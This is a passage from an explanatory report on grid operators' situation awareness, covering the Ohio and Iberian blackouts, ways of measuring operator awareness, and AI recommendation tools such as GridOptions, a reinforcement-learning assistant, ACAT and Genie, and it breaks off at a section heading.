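An operator who had noticed all this would still have overestimated the reserves. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so when their output fell they absorbed less, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Several large conventional plants provided less voltage support than the rules required. Some plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and control-room operators could not monitor most rooftop solar panels.

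Responsibility for this is disputed. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid and has an obvious interest in the conclusion, maintains that its reactors worked correctly and that fixed devices like these cannot replace the continuous control that certain power plants were obliged to provide. The ENTSO-E panel counts both the plants' performance and the manual reactors among the contributing factors. On either account, part of the operators' understanding of the grid was wrong because equipment did not behave as the rules required, and watching the screens more closely would not have corrected it.

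Then the time ran out:

- **12:32:00** Voltages begin to rise at many points on the grid.
- **12:32:57** A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation.
- **12:33:16** Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz.
- **12:33:17** A further 928 MW begins to disconnect across five provinces.
- **12:33:21** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and disconnected more plants. The separation from France came 24 seconds after the first big loss, whereas the operators in Ohio had an hour between losing their first line and the start of the cascade. Cutting off customers, the remedy for the Ohio blackout, would not have worked here because it lightens the load on the lines and tends to raise voltage further. The automatic load-shedding schemes operated as designed, but they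 were designed mainly for falling frequency.

Situation awareness could therefore have helped only earlier, in the morning or in the ten minutes between the second oscillation and the final voltage rise. Even then, operators would have needed to know how hundreds of plants would behave at voltages just above normal.

### What a recommendation tool could have changed

None of these control rooms had an AI recommendation tool. Whether one would have helped depends mostly on where it got its data.

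FirstEnergy's breaker readings stayed valid throughout. A tool that read them directly and ran on its own computers could have detected the loss of the first line at 15:05 and determined that the grid was no longer N-1 secure. That would have given the operators 26 minutes before the second line failed. If the tool had run on the alarm servers, it would have failed when they did and given no warning.

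At MISO, a tool that depended on the state estimator would have been unavailable or unreliable for most of the afternoon. Worse, it might have kept running on an outdated model, as the line-monitoring program did, and recommended sending power over a line that had already tripped.

A tool would not have detected the danger from the trees in any case, because someone had to go and look to learn that a tree was too close to a line. All three lines failed while carrying no more than their emergency ratings, so any software that relied on those ratings would have classed the lines as safe. FirstEnergy had also calculated many of its ratings by assuming that a wind of 6.3 feet per second would cool the lines, but the wind that afternoon was at most about 2 feet per second.

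A recommendation tool seems most promising for preventing mistakes about the effects of actions. A simulation could have shown AEP and PJM that cutting trades wouldn't relieve the overload, and shown E.ON's operators that joining the substation sections would raise the current. Neither calculation needed AI, and in the American case the program was already available. The advantage of a recommendation tool would have been running the calculation unasked and showing the result to the person deciding. It could also have brought the 2011 transformer warning, which nobody saw, to the operators' attention. But a tool at E.ON with the wrong limit for RWE's end of the line could have labelled an unsafe action as safe, and a tool in the Southwest without a model of the neighbouring networks would have missed the same overloads as the operators.

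In Spain, a tool that accounted for voltage as well as oscillations might have proposed reconnecting reactors sooner, or damping the oscillations in a way that raised voltage less. It would also have needed information about which plants would fail to provide the required support, and a model built from the rules would have assumed that they all complied. After 12:32:57, an operator would not have had time to read even a perfect recommendation, agree to it and switch a reactor by hand. The expert panel recommended that grid companies control their reactors automatically.

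## How is situation awareness measured in a control room?

Investigators know from recorded phone calls what FirstEnergy's operators believed in August 2003. A company that wants to know whether a new display or AI tool helps its operators can't wait for a blackout to get such evidence, so it has to measure situation awareness beforehand, usually in a simulator. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counts 38 instruments for this. They use factual questions, self-ratings, observer ratings, or physical signals such as eye movements. The choice matters because two methods can give different results for the same operator.

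### Deciding what to ask

A grid produces thousands of readings, more than any operator needs to know. Researchers decide which facts matter using goal-directed task analysis, a method Endsley described. They ask experienced operators about the goals of the job, work out which decisions each goal requires, and list what someone must perceive, understand and anticipate to make each decision. They then turn the list into questions. In *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness*, a study of intensive-care teams, experts named the main goals of each simulated emergency, and the researchers wrote 13 questions for one case and 26 for another.

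Grid researchers can build on existing goal-directed task analyses. Gooris, Peres and colleagues (2022) note in *The Use of Eye Tracking as a Measure of Situation Awareness* that work after the 2003 blackout produced one for transmission operators. *The awareness of operators* (2024) adds one for the centres that defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

For the two-line grid described earlier, the goal of keeping the grid secure might lead to these questions:

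| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | How much power is each line carrying? | 300 MW |
| 2, comprehension | If one line failed now, how much would the other carry? | 600 MW, which is 120% of its limit |
| 3, projection | If you shift 100 MW south and do nothing else, when will the grid next be insecure? | In the third hour |

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, each question should concern something the operator needs to know and have an answer that can be scored as right or wrong. This makes the scoring objective, but choosing the questions still takes judgment. Experts tend to list what has mattered before, so a list for an Ohio control room in early 2003 could easily have left out whether the alarm program was running. An AI tool also adds to what operators need to know, including whether the tool is still receiving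 data, so a list made before the tool was introduced will have gaps.

### Freezing the simulator

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests what an operator knows at a given moment:

1. The operator works through a realistic scenario in a simulator.
2. At a moment the operator can't predict, the researcher stops the simulation and hides the displays.
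3. The operator answers a batch of questions from memory.
4. The simulation resumes where it stopped, and the researcher repeats the freeze later.
5. Afterwards, the researcher compares the answers with the simulator's data and with experts' answers, and works out the share correct at each level.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* summarizes the usual advice. Operators should have three to five practice runs, and the first freeze should come after at least three minutes. Each scenario should have two or three freezes, three to six minutes apart. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions. Answers need not be exact. In *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), researchers asked people running a simulated nuclear plant for the approximate range of pressures and temperatures,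 and then for the type of accident and the location of the fault.

Researchers often depart from this advice. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) tested 41 people, 33 of them licensed nuclear operators, on a simulated burst tube in a steam generator. The simulation stopped immediately after they diagnosed the fault and again after they corrected it. Fixed stops make it easy to compare people at the same stage of the work. But operators probably understand the plant unusually well just after finishing a diagnosis, and the scores provide little information about the confused minutes before it.

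The human-factors researchers Sarter and Woods raised a more basic objection, that the questions may change the awareness they are meant to measure. An operator who has just answered a question about spare generation may well check it when the screens come back. Freezes also penalise operators who know where to find a number but haven't memorised it. Endsley's 2021 review, which *Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises, partly answers these objections. The review found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory, and none of the 11 studies that checked found that freezes harmed performance or added workload. These findings don't rule out a change in awareness itself. SAGAT can also only be used in a simulator, because a live grid can't be frozen.

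### The same total, a different operator

Suppose an operator works through two comparable scenarios, one without a recommendation tool and one with it. Each has three freezes of 12 questions, four at each level, which makes 12 questions per level. The results are invented:

| Level | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | 9 of 12 (75%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | +2 |
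| 2, comprehension | 10 of 12 (83%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 0 |
| 3, projection | 7 of 12 (58%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | −3 |
| Total | 26 of 36 (72%) | 25 of 36 (69%) | −1 |

With the tool, this operator noticed more of what was happening but could anticipate much less of what came next, so the total score barely changed. Perhaps the tool highlighted the heavily loaded lines and did the forecasting itself. If it then failed, the operator would lack some of the knowledge needed to forecast without it.

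The total also depends on how many questions the researchers wrote at each level. If they had written 24 perception questions instead of 12, and the operator had answered them at the same rates, the total out of 48 would have risen from 35 without the tool to 36 with it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* therefore advises keeping the levels separate. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight-simulator study, instead combined the answers to 38 questions at all three levels into one score.

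Separate scores can vary a lot by chance because 12 questions aren't many. An operator with an even chance of answering each projection question correctly, with or without the tool, would still get at least three fewer right with it about 15% of the time. One operator's result is only a reason to look further, but chance would be very unlikely to produce an average drop of three across twenty operators.

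### Questions during the work

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks one question at a time without freezing the simulation. The operator keeps working with the displays visible, and the researcher records both the answer and how long it took. Operators can delay a question until they are ready for it. In a control room, someone playing a colleague could ask the question by telephone, similar to AEP's calls to FirstEnergy about the tripped line.

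Operators get credit on SPAM for knowing where to look, which suits a job with dozens of screens. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the operator may have been unaware or just busy. If operators put questions off until a quiet moment, the researcher learns least about the busy moments, when awareness is most at risk. The questions also add work, and in Endsley's review, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM worsened performance or workload.

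### Asking operators to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much cheaper. After the exercise, operators rate ten items in three groups, which *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sets out. Three items concern the demands of the situation (how unstable, complex and variable it was). Four concern the supply of attention, such as concentration and spare capacity, and three concern understanding, meaning how much information the operator had, how good it was and how familiar the situation felt. The score is

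*understanding − (demand − supply)*

Suppose an operator rates each item from 1 to 7, and without a tool the ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 15 for demand and 20 for supply. The score is 15 − (15 − 20) = 20. With the tool, the work feels calmer and demand falls to 9, while the other sums stay the same. The score is now 15 − (9 − 20) = 26, six points higher, although the operator's rating of their own understanding hasn't changed.

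Even the understanding items measure what operators think they know. The FirstEnergy operator who saw no problem because he saw no alarms might have given himself a high rating at 15:19. People also tend to rate their awareness higher when an exercise ended well. Self-ratings are still useful alongside factual questions, because a mistaken operator who is confident has less reason to check than one who is unsure.

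### Following the eyes

Eye tracking collects data throughout an exercise without interrupting the participants. Gooris and colleagues tried it at Texas A&M University with three experienced students, who stood in for operators on a simulated grid with 42 buses. In the scenario, a tornado disconnected three lines, and the participants had to prevent a cascade and keep equipment within its limits while cutting off as few customers as possible. They first worked through the scenario while thinking aloud, and in a later session they also wore eye trackers.

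The clearest result was for the generator control window, which contained the set point (the output the operator asks for) and the generator's minimum and maximum output.

| Part of the window | Fixations (pauses of the gaze) | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Set-point controls | about 38 | about 16.8 seconds |
| Generator limits | about 12 | about 3.6 seconds |

Participants often asked a generator for more power than it could produce, and got no extra power. Gooris and colleagues concluded that the prominent set point had drawn attention away from the limits. They suggested making the limits more visible, or adding a warning when a request exceeds the maximum.

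The conclusion is plausible, but the impossible requests are better evidence for it than the eye movements. Participants had to use the set-point controls to change the output, so even a perfectly informed operator would have looked there longer. Also, 3.6 seconds is enough to read two numbers. Fixations are ambiguous too. Gooris and colleagues acknowledge that a high number of fixations may indicate an inefficient search, and that long ones may indicate difficulty extracting the information.

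The pilot study compared the eye data with an analysis of what participants said while thinking aloud, which had identified 16 objects, 26 actions and 15 mental models. It didn't compare the eye data with a SAGAT score, so it can't establish that gaze measures situation awareness in a grid control room, though it did help to find a badly designed window.

Eye tracking mostly measures level 1 (perception), and only part of it, since people can look at something without taking it in. A tracker in Ohio could have recorded that an operator looked at the flat line on a wall chart, but not whether the operator thought the line meant a steady grid or a dead instrument.

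### Coding what operators say

Operators working together have to explain themselves to one another, and researchers can analyse what they say. Greitzer and Podmore, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tried this in their restoration exercise, in which three operators and a reliability coordinator reconnected two parts of a grid. The voltage was too high at one end of the line between them and too low at the other.

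They listed every noun in the conversation (72 objects), every combination of a verb and a noun (55 actions), and every remark or question about the state of the grid (42 remarks, only nine of them about the future). They then colour-coded the text by the speaker's level of awareness, using red where someone could have reached level 2 but hadn't.

The analysis also shows that nobody mentions a crucial idea until step 82. Like the lightly loaded lines in Spain, a high-voltage line that is open at one end raises the voltage at the other. The operators could therefore solve both problems by disconnecting the line where the voltage was too high and connecting it where the voltage was too low. Once someone mentions this, the group soon agrees on a plan. SAGAT would have revealed that the idea was missing only if someone had thought to ask about it.

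Greitzer and Podmore refer to transcripts of operators' conversations in their summary, but they write in their account of the method that industry experts developed the script. If the conversations were scripted, the idea appears at step 82 because the scriptwriters put it there, and the study demonstrates a way of coding conversation without showing how real operators think. The method also misses what operators know but don't say. That could be a serious gap in research on AI tools, because someone working alone with a recommendation on a screen may say nothing.

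### Do the methods agree, and do they predict performance?

Different measures of situation awareness often give results that don't match. Most of the studies in *Measuring Situation Awareness* that compared SART with factual questions found no significant correlation. Ten studies compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, and four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure.

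SAGAT has the best record of detecting differences in awareness that researchers expected to find, for example between two displays. In Endsley's review, it did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the recommended procedure. The figure for SPAM was 64%.

There are three reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Endsley invented SAGAT, although many other people ran the studies. Where a method found no difference, there may not have been one. Bakdash and colleagues also objected that the review's selection of statistically significant results can exaggerate how well SAGAT predicts performance.

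The broadest recent evidence on performance is *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies that reports a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. The closest evidence from the power industry comes from Ofte and colleagues, who gave SAGAT to eleven of the industry's professional cyber-security operators during a realistic simulated network incident. Operators with higher awareness performed better, as did those with more experience, and awareness still predicted performance after the researchers controlled for experience.

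With only eleven people, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.6 to pass the usual significance test, so a study this size can detect only strong relationships and is likely to overstate those it finds. In a cyber-defence competition, researchers at Pacific Northwest found only a weak correlation between their measure of awareness and the defenders' scores (*Situational Awareness as a Measure of Performance in Cyber Security Collaborative Work*). Neither group was managing power flows, so the size of the effect for grid operators remains uncertain.

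A moderate link between awareness and performance is roughly what one would expect if being aware of a situation and choosing an action are separate, as Wickens stressed. A recommendation tool could weaken the link further, because an operator can act correctly on good advice without understanding the grid. Researchers testing such a tool therefore can't infer awareness from performance.

### Trust, workload and usability

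Questionnaires about trust, workload and usability are easy to run, but good scores don't show that operators understand the situation. Trust is about willingness to rely on the tool, workload is about the effort of the task, and usability is about how easily people can work the tool. None of these questionnaires includes questions about what is happening on the grid, so the answers can't show whether an operator misunderstands it.

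Trust and situation awareness scores can move in opposite directions, so a trust questionnaire alone can miss a loss of awareness. The driving study *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* varied drivers' moods and the reliability of an in-car assistant. Happiness and high reliability both increased trust. Reliability made no difference to awareness, with drivers of both the reliable and the unreliable assistant answering 81.25% of the level 1 SAGAT questions correctly. Happy drivers did worse than those in a neutral mood, answering 70% correctly against 88% at level 1 and 40% against 65% at level 2.

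Workload is also a poor guide to situation awareness, because it may fall when a tool organises information well and leaves the operator time to think ahead, or when the operator stops checking. In the two-line grid, an operator who accepts the 100 MW shift without asking why has little work to do and might well rate the tool highly for usability. Another operator, who recalculates what would happen if a line failed and asks when the idle station must start, would report more effort and perhaps less trust, but could keep working if the tool stopped.

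## What do AI recommendation tools for grid operators do, and how do they work?

In a real control room, it matters how a tool arrives at a recommendation like the 100 MW shift in the two-line grid, because tools built in different ways make different mistakes and leave different information off the screen. Some use optimisation to search through possible actions, and others use a neural network trained on simulated grids. A newer group uses a language model, which is software that generates text, to look up information or run other programs.

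Much of the work on remedial actions concerns topological actions (switching), which cost almost nothing, while redispatch is expensive. Germany spent €3.3 billion on managing congestion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*. Switching rarely removes all the congestion, but it can reduce the redispatch needed. However, there are far too many ways to switch a grid for anyone to try them all by hand.

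### Searching through a million versions of the grid

A typical substation has two busbars, which are the long conductors its lines connect to. A switch called a busbar coupler joins the two busbars. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, with each line connected to one half or the other.

A substation with six lines can be split in 25 ways if at least two lines must stay on each busbar. A grid with nine such substations, each either whole or split, has more than 5 trillion possible configurations. If no more than three substations may be split at once, about 1.3 million remain.

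The six lines are invented, but the other rules belong to GridOptions, a tool built by the Dutch transmission company TenneT. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe its first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the 110,000-volt grid where new solar parks have changed the usual flows. Operators check the next day's forecast in the evening and can wait about an hour for suggestions. The full method has seven steps:

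1. Load TenneT's grid model and its forecasts of generation and consumption for every time step of the next day.
2. Calculate the flows for every permitted topology at every time step, both with everything in service and after each single failure.
3. Discard topologies that cause overloads, and favour those that stay usable for many hours in a row.
4. Join the remaining topologies into strategies, each of which specifies the topology for every time step of the day.
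5. Group similar strategies and keep 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
6. Recalculate these with the full simulator that TenneT uses in daily operation.
7. Show the results to the operator.

The second step is fast because it uses a simplified calculation, known as the DC approximation, that ignores voltage and reactive power. With this simplification, the effect of losing a line takes one multiplication and one addition:

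*new flow on line A = old flow on A + d × old flow on the lost line*

Here *d* is the share of the lost line's power that moves onto line A. In the two-line grid *d* is 1, so the new flow is 300 + 1 × 300 = 600 MW. If a third path lowered *d* to 0.7, the new flow would be 510 MW.

The fourth step balances five objectives: low flows with everything in service, low flows after a failure, few switching times, few open couplers, and small changes from one topology to the next. The tool assigns a penalty to each move from a topology at one time step to a topology at the next. The best strategy is the sequence of topologies with the lowest total penalty over the day. That sequence depends on how much weight each objective gets, so the tool draws many sets of weights at random and finds several good sequences for each.

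An invented day with three periods shows why the weights matter. In the default topology, the worst loading after a failure is 80% in the morning, 115% at midday and 85% in the evening. With one substation split, it is 95%, 90% and 96%. The default is therefore ruled out at midday. Let the cost of a strategy be the sum of its three loadings plus a penalty for each change of topology during the day:

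| Strategy | Sum of loadings | Changes | Cheapest if the penalty per change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, split, default | 255 | 2 | below 11 |
| Default, split, split | 266 | 1 | between 11 and 15 |
| Split all day | 281 | 0 | above 15 |

No calculation can determine which of these an operator should prefer, and GridOptions leaves that choice to the operator. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, therefore class the tool as Evaluative AI, a design that gives evidence for and against several options instead of one answer to accept or reject.

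### What a GridOptions user sees

The operator first sees the default strategy, which keeps every coupler closed all day and which operators prefer when it is feasible. A table shows the highest loading in each time step, both with everything in service and after the worst single failure, and marks high values in yellow or red. If any value is red, the operator adds other strategies to the table and compares them. Other screens list which failure would overload which line. A drawing of each substation shows the switches to move. The operator then arranges the switching, because the tool can't send commands to the grid.

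Viebahn and colleagues broke this routine into 20 steps when they evaluated the tool with its users. Only the fourth step, choosing the data source, changes the data behind every later screen. If an operator picks an old forecast at that step, the analysis will be complete and look plausible, but it will be for the wrong day.

The screen doesn't show the weights, the strategies that the tool discarded, or options that the first version never considered, such as redispatch or switching outside the nine substations. Voltage isn't one of the five objectives, and the search treats the forecast as certain. Viebahn and colleagues list possible extensions, including voltage, redispatch, a check against real-time data, a map of the whole network, and a way for operators to test their own ideas.

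TenneT also left most of the search out of the first deployment. Running it every evening took too long, and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar strategies each day. Instead, staff ran the search offline on past days and agreed a fixed shortlist with the operators, to be updated perhaps once a month. Each day the tool only calculates how the strategies on that list would perform. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) calls real-time topology optimisation impractical for operators and likewise proposes choosing a small set of topologies beforehand, for different combinations of wind and consumption.

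The published results are promising but limited. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, and that the tool's proposals were significantly better than those operators usually consider. If a failure would push a line to 115% of its limit, a 10% cut would leave it overloaded at 103.5%, while a 20% cut would bring it down to 92%. These figures come from calculated flows and don't measure how many overloads or how much redispatch operators have avoided since they began using the tool.

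### Learning by trial and error in a simulated grid

GridOptions computes its strategies from a model of the grid and does not learn from previous searches. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, software called an agent learns by trying actions in a simulator and receiving a reward when they turn out well. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Austrian company enliteAI turned such an agent into an assistant for operators.

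One AI recommendation agent was trained in Grid2Op, a simulator from the French company RTE, on a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives the load on each line, the topology, and the state of generators and consumers. It then chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the result. The reward depends on the total amount by which lines exceed their limits over time.

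The training method is a version of AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go. The agent starts from each state and explores a tree of possible actions, the states they lead to, and the actions available there. The results are used to train a neural network to recognise which actions are worth exploring, so later searches spend less time on bad ones.

As an assistant, the software works in a loop:

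1. A state observer watches the grid for unexpected events and for lines that are about to exceed their limits.
2. When it finds a problem, the agent searches for an action, or a sequence of actions, that would solve it.
3. The screen shows the best candidates in order, with their simulated effect on the congestion and a contingency analysis of the resulting grid.
4. The operator compares them, can test them in a simulation, and confirms one.
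5. The software applies that action, and the observer starts again from the new state.

The search takes less than three seconds. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), an earlier paper on the same agent, reports a time of under one second. Either leaves the operator most of the available time, which ranges from a few minutes to several hours.

The neural network only suggests which actions to test, and a physical simulation predicts what each one would do. If the network is poorly trained, the most likely result is that a good option is missing from the list. The predictions for the listed options can still be right, but they will be wrong if the grid model or the forecast is wrong.

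Fuxjäger and colleagues tested the second problem by having the agent plan its switching for one forecast, then changing the wind. In two tests all wind output was 10% higher or lower than forecast, and in two others it was 25% higher in one half of the grid and 25% lower in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made it much worse, with overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. They suggest building a test of this kind into the assistant, since an operator who sees only the expected result can't tell whether an action would still work if the forecast were wrong.

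Another experiment gave the operator a dial between switching and redispatch. At 0 the agent uses only redispatch, and at 1 it uses only switching. The results cover nearly 250 simulated days with congestion:

| Setting | Congestion left, compared with doing nothing | Switching, compared with switching only | Redispatch, compared with redispatch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
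| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

A mixture of the two remedies works better than either alone. Turning the dial from 0 to 0.25 changes little, but turning it from 0.25 to 0.5 removes most of the redispatch. Operators can't tell this from the setting itself, so they would have to learn it from experience or see the resulting plans side by side.

All of these results come from a simulator. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would skip switching actions that bring little benefit, and they say there is "still a long way to a real control room". The reward also covers only overloaded lines, so training does not teach an agent to prevent high voltages like those that brought down the Spanish grid, unless they cause an overload.

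### ACAT: a neural network that checks the remedy

The AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recommends actions for dealing with the problems that contingency analysis finds. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the work ACAT is meant to speed up with a simulated grid on which losing one line would drop the voltage to 80% of its normal value. The operations manual in this example allows 15 minutes to deal with the problem. An operator working by hand checks whether nearby equipment could raise the voltage, whether a nearby generator is already running and, if not, whether one could start. The operator then starts a generator and, because that isn't enough, cuts off customers at one substation.

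ACAT is designed to give operators a finished list of actions. To prepare it, developers simulate many situations on one particular grid, with different amounts of generation and consumption. They use a contingency analysis program to find the violations in each situation, then train a neural network on the results. When a new problem comes up, a separate algorithm compares the present generation and consumption with known stable states of the grid and works out steps that would bring the grid to one of those states. The neural network then checks whether those steps would cause further violations. A large monitor displays the steps as text, naming the substations and what to do at each.

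The reinforcement-learning assistant uses a physical simulation to check its neural network's suggestions, whereas ACAT uses a neural network to do the checking. That network's answer is a prediction learned from examples, and will be less reliable in situations unlike them. Operators would therefore need to test ACAT's solutions in a simulator, as they do their own. They can also alter or ignore the recommendation.

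When Wenskovitch and colleagues tried ACAT with a pilot participant, it was at level 3 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, meaning that its basic functions worked in experiments but not yet in a realistic setting. It had learned about failures of lines and transformers on a single grid model with a fixed topology. This is a severe restriction because ACAT's advice would not account for changes in topology, such as an operator splitting a substation on the advice of a tool like GridOptions.

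### Language models that look up, write and calculate

Language-model assistants mostly do other work. The best-documented example is Genie, which the software company OATI built for the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), the organisation that runs most of California's grid. Genie helps staff review requests for outages, which in the industry means taking lines or generators out of service, usually without any customer losing power.

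Genie consists of several agents (language-model programs that each have one task and access to certain data). Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes what they did in 2025. One read each request, including the free-text notes, and used the ISO's dictionary of operational terms to flag possible discrepancies. Another searched past outages for similar equipment, places and procedures. A third wrote a nightly summary. Staff could also ask which of several hundred operating procedures applied to a request and go straight to the relevant paragraphs.

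Genie searches records and writes summaries, and the quality of both depends on the records. A reviewer can see the flags, the summary and the retrieved passages, but not a relevant past outage that the search missed. Genie can flag a maintenance request that deserves a closer look, but a power-flow calculation is needed to determine whether the grid would remain N-1 secure with the line out.

A language model can answer a question like that reliably only if it passes the calculation to other software. If an operator of the two-line grid asks how much line B would carry if line A failed, the assistant must identify the line, fetch the current grid model, have a power-flow program remove line A, and copy the result, 600 MW, into its reply. A model that skipped those steps could still write "600 MW", because it can do simple arithmetic. But for a grid with hundreds of lines, it could just as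 easily write a believable but wrong number, and the operator couldn't tell the difference from the reply alone.

*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel, describes agents designed by researchers at Pacific Northwest. The agents call conventional power-flow programs, check for overloads and voltage problems, look for equipment that could help, and run contingency analysis again on the action they recommend. The researchers warned that language models make up categories of data and sometimes ignore instructions, and that stale data leads to wrong answers. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells such software, so the article is a useful guide to what developers are attempting but weak evidence of how well the software works.

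GridCompanion, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, gathers information from a control room's existing programs and helps with fault analysis, grid data and documentation. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reports that it runs on the grid company's own computers, with models such as Mistral Small 4. Its connection is reported to be read-only, so it can't open a breaker, though it can still give an operator a wrong explanation. The article lists load-flow analysis among GridCompanion's uses but doesn't specify whether it starts new calculations or interprets results from other software.

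### What is in use in late 2026

GridOptions has the strongest evidence of real use among tools that recommend remedial actions. In 2025 Viebahn and colleagues described it as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room. Its user group was small, with eight senior operators working with a small part of one country's grid.

Genie's status is less certain. The California ISO's chief executive confirmed a pilot project in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025). According to Latitude Media, operators were testing Genie's four agents one at a time as of July 2025, with the aim of adding them to the outage software by December. Khuhro reports that the system is now in production and analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes each night. The California ISO's review of 2026 mentions investment in "artificial intelligence readiness",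 which is too general to confirm this. Genie is probably in regular use, but the claim that it is in production comes from the company that sells it, and the processing time doesn't show how often Genie's flags are right.

Planners at two European transmission companies are testing the optimiser in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*. They use it to check the grid for the coming hours and days, so the trial does not yet test decisions made under pressure. GridCompanion, another tool, has begun its first trials in working grid environments, according to VDE dialog.

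Other software exists, but there is no evidence that operators rely on it. Elia Group, which owns transmission companies in Belgium and Germany, has a topology optimiser called ToOp that runs on graphics processors. It discards a solution only if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on any other. It would keep all three strategies in the table for the invented day. It would discard the strategy of splitting the substation in the morning and at midday, then returning to the default, because the loadings add up to 270 with one change, and another strategy has a total of 266 with one change.

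AINETUS is an open-source collection of parts for building an assistant, developed by the European research project AI4REALNET. According to Bessa's *AINETUS*, the parts include reinforcement-learning agents, a neural network that estimates power flows, and an interface that shows operators the grid, notifications and suggestions. One component is designed to predict when an agent is about to fail, which could help an operator decide when to stop relying on it. The partners planned to combine the parts on a machine at RTE in April 2026, and the research project runs until March 2027. Anyone can now use the software, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, but that does not mean it is ready for a control room.

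Much of the rest is research or announcements:

- In the United States, the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to support operators in real time, as Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports. Funding a tool doesn't put it in front of an operator.
- In Germany, Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *ODAL* describes a project to detect unusual grid conditions, explain them and recommend actions. The partners intend to build the functions into the modular control system of the transmission company 50Hertz and test them in a real-time simulation.
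- In Britain, NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* predicts that such optimisation will become an essential daily tool. The project ended with a plan for an international community to develop a usable one.
- In the Nordic countries, *Real-time calculation and visualization of corrective actions* presents an optimiser that finds actions to take after a failure has happened, with mathematical guarantees that they will keep the grid secure.

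PJM, the American grid coordinator that telephoned FirstEnergy in 2003, uses AI to review applications to connect new power plants. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) discusses AI uses in operations, including outage planning and operator training, only as possibilities. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, says "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

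### From displaying information to acting alone

How much a tool leaves to the operator has little to do with how advanced it is. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists automatic generation control among the standard control-room systems. It adjusts power stations to hold the frequency steady without anyone's approval, and grids have used it for decades. The language models in GridCompanion are far more sophisticated, but they can't change anything.

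| Degree of automation | What the operator still does | Example | Data the example depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays information | Finds, chooses and carries out a remedy | Contingency analysis | State estimate, grid model, list of failures |
| Finds and summarises | The same, with less searching | Genie | Outage requests, past outages, operating procedures |
| | | GridCompanion | Whatever the connected programs hold |
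| Proposes actions | Chooses and carries out | GridOptions | Next-day grid model and forecasts |
| | | ACAT | Current generation and consumption, training cases for one topology |
| Acts after approval | Chooses and confirms | Reinforcement-learning assistant | Live grid state, short-term forecast, simulator |
| Acts alone | Monitors and intervenes | Automatic generation control | Live frequency and power exchanges with neighbouring grids |

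Viebahn and colleagues use the term "assistance mode" for a tool that offers advice while a person makes and carries out every decision. The first AI tools in transmission control rooms remain in this mode, according to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology. Making a tool more autonomous can take very little new technology. Fuxjäger and colleagues' agent learned to run a simulated grid by itself and became an assistant when they added a list of options and a button to confirm the choice, so removing the button would make it autonomous again.

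A tool's input data matters as much as its degree of automation. GridOptions prepares its strategies from the evening's forecast. If a line trips the next morning, the strategies are still based on that line being in service until someone reruns the calculation with a new grid model. The reinforcement-learning assistant would start from the new state within seconds, but only if its live data showed that the line had tripped. In 2003, the model in MISO's line-monitoring program did not show that a line had tripped.

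## How can recommendations and explanations improve an operator's understanding?

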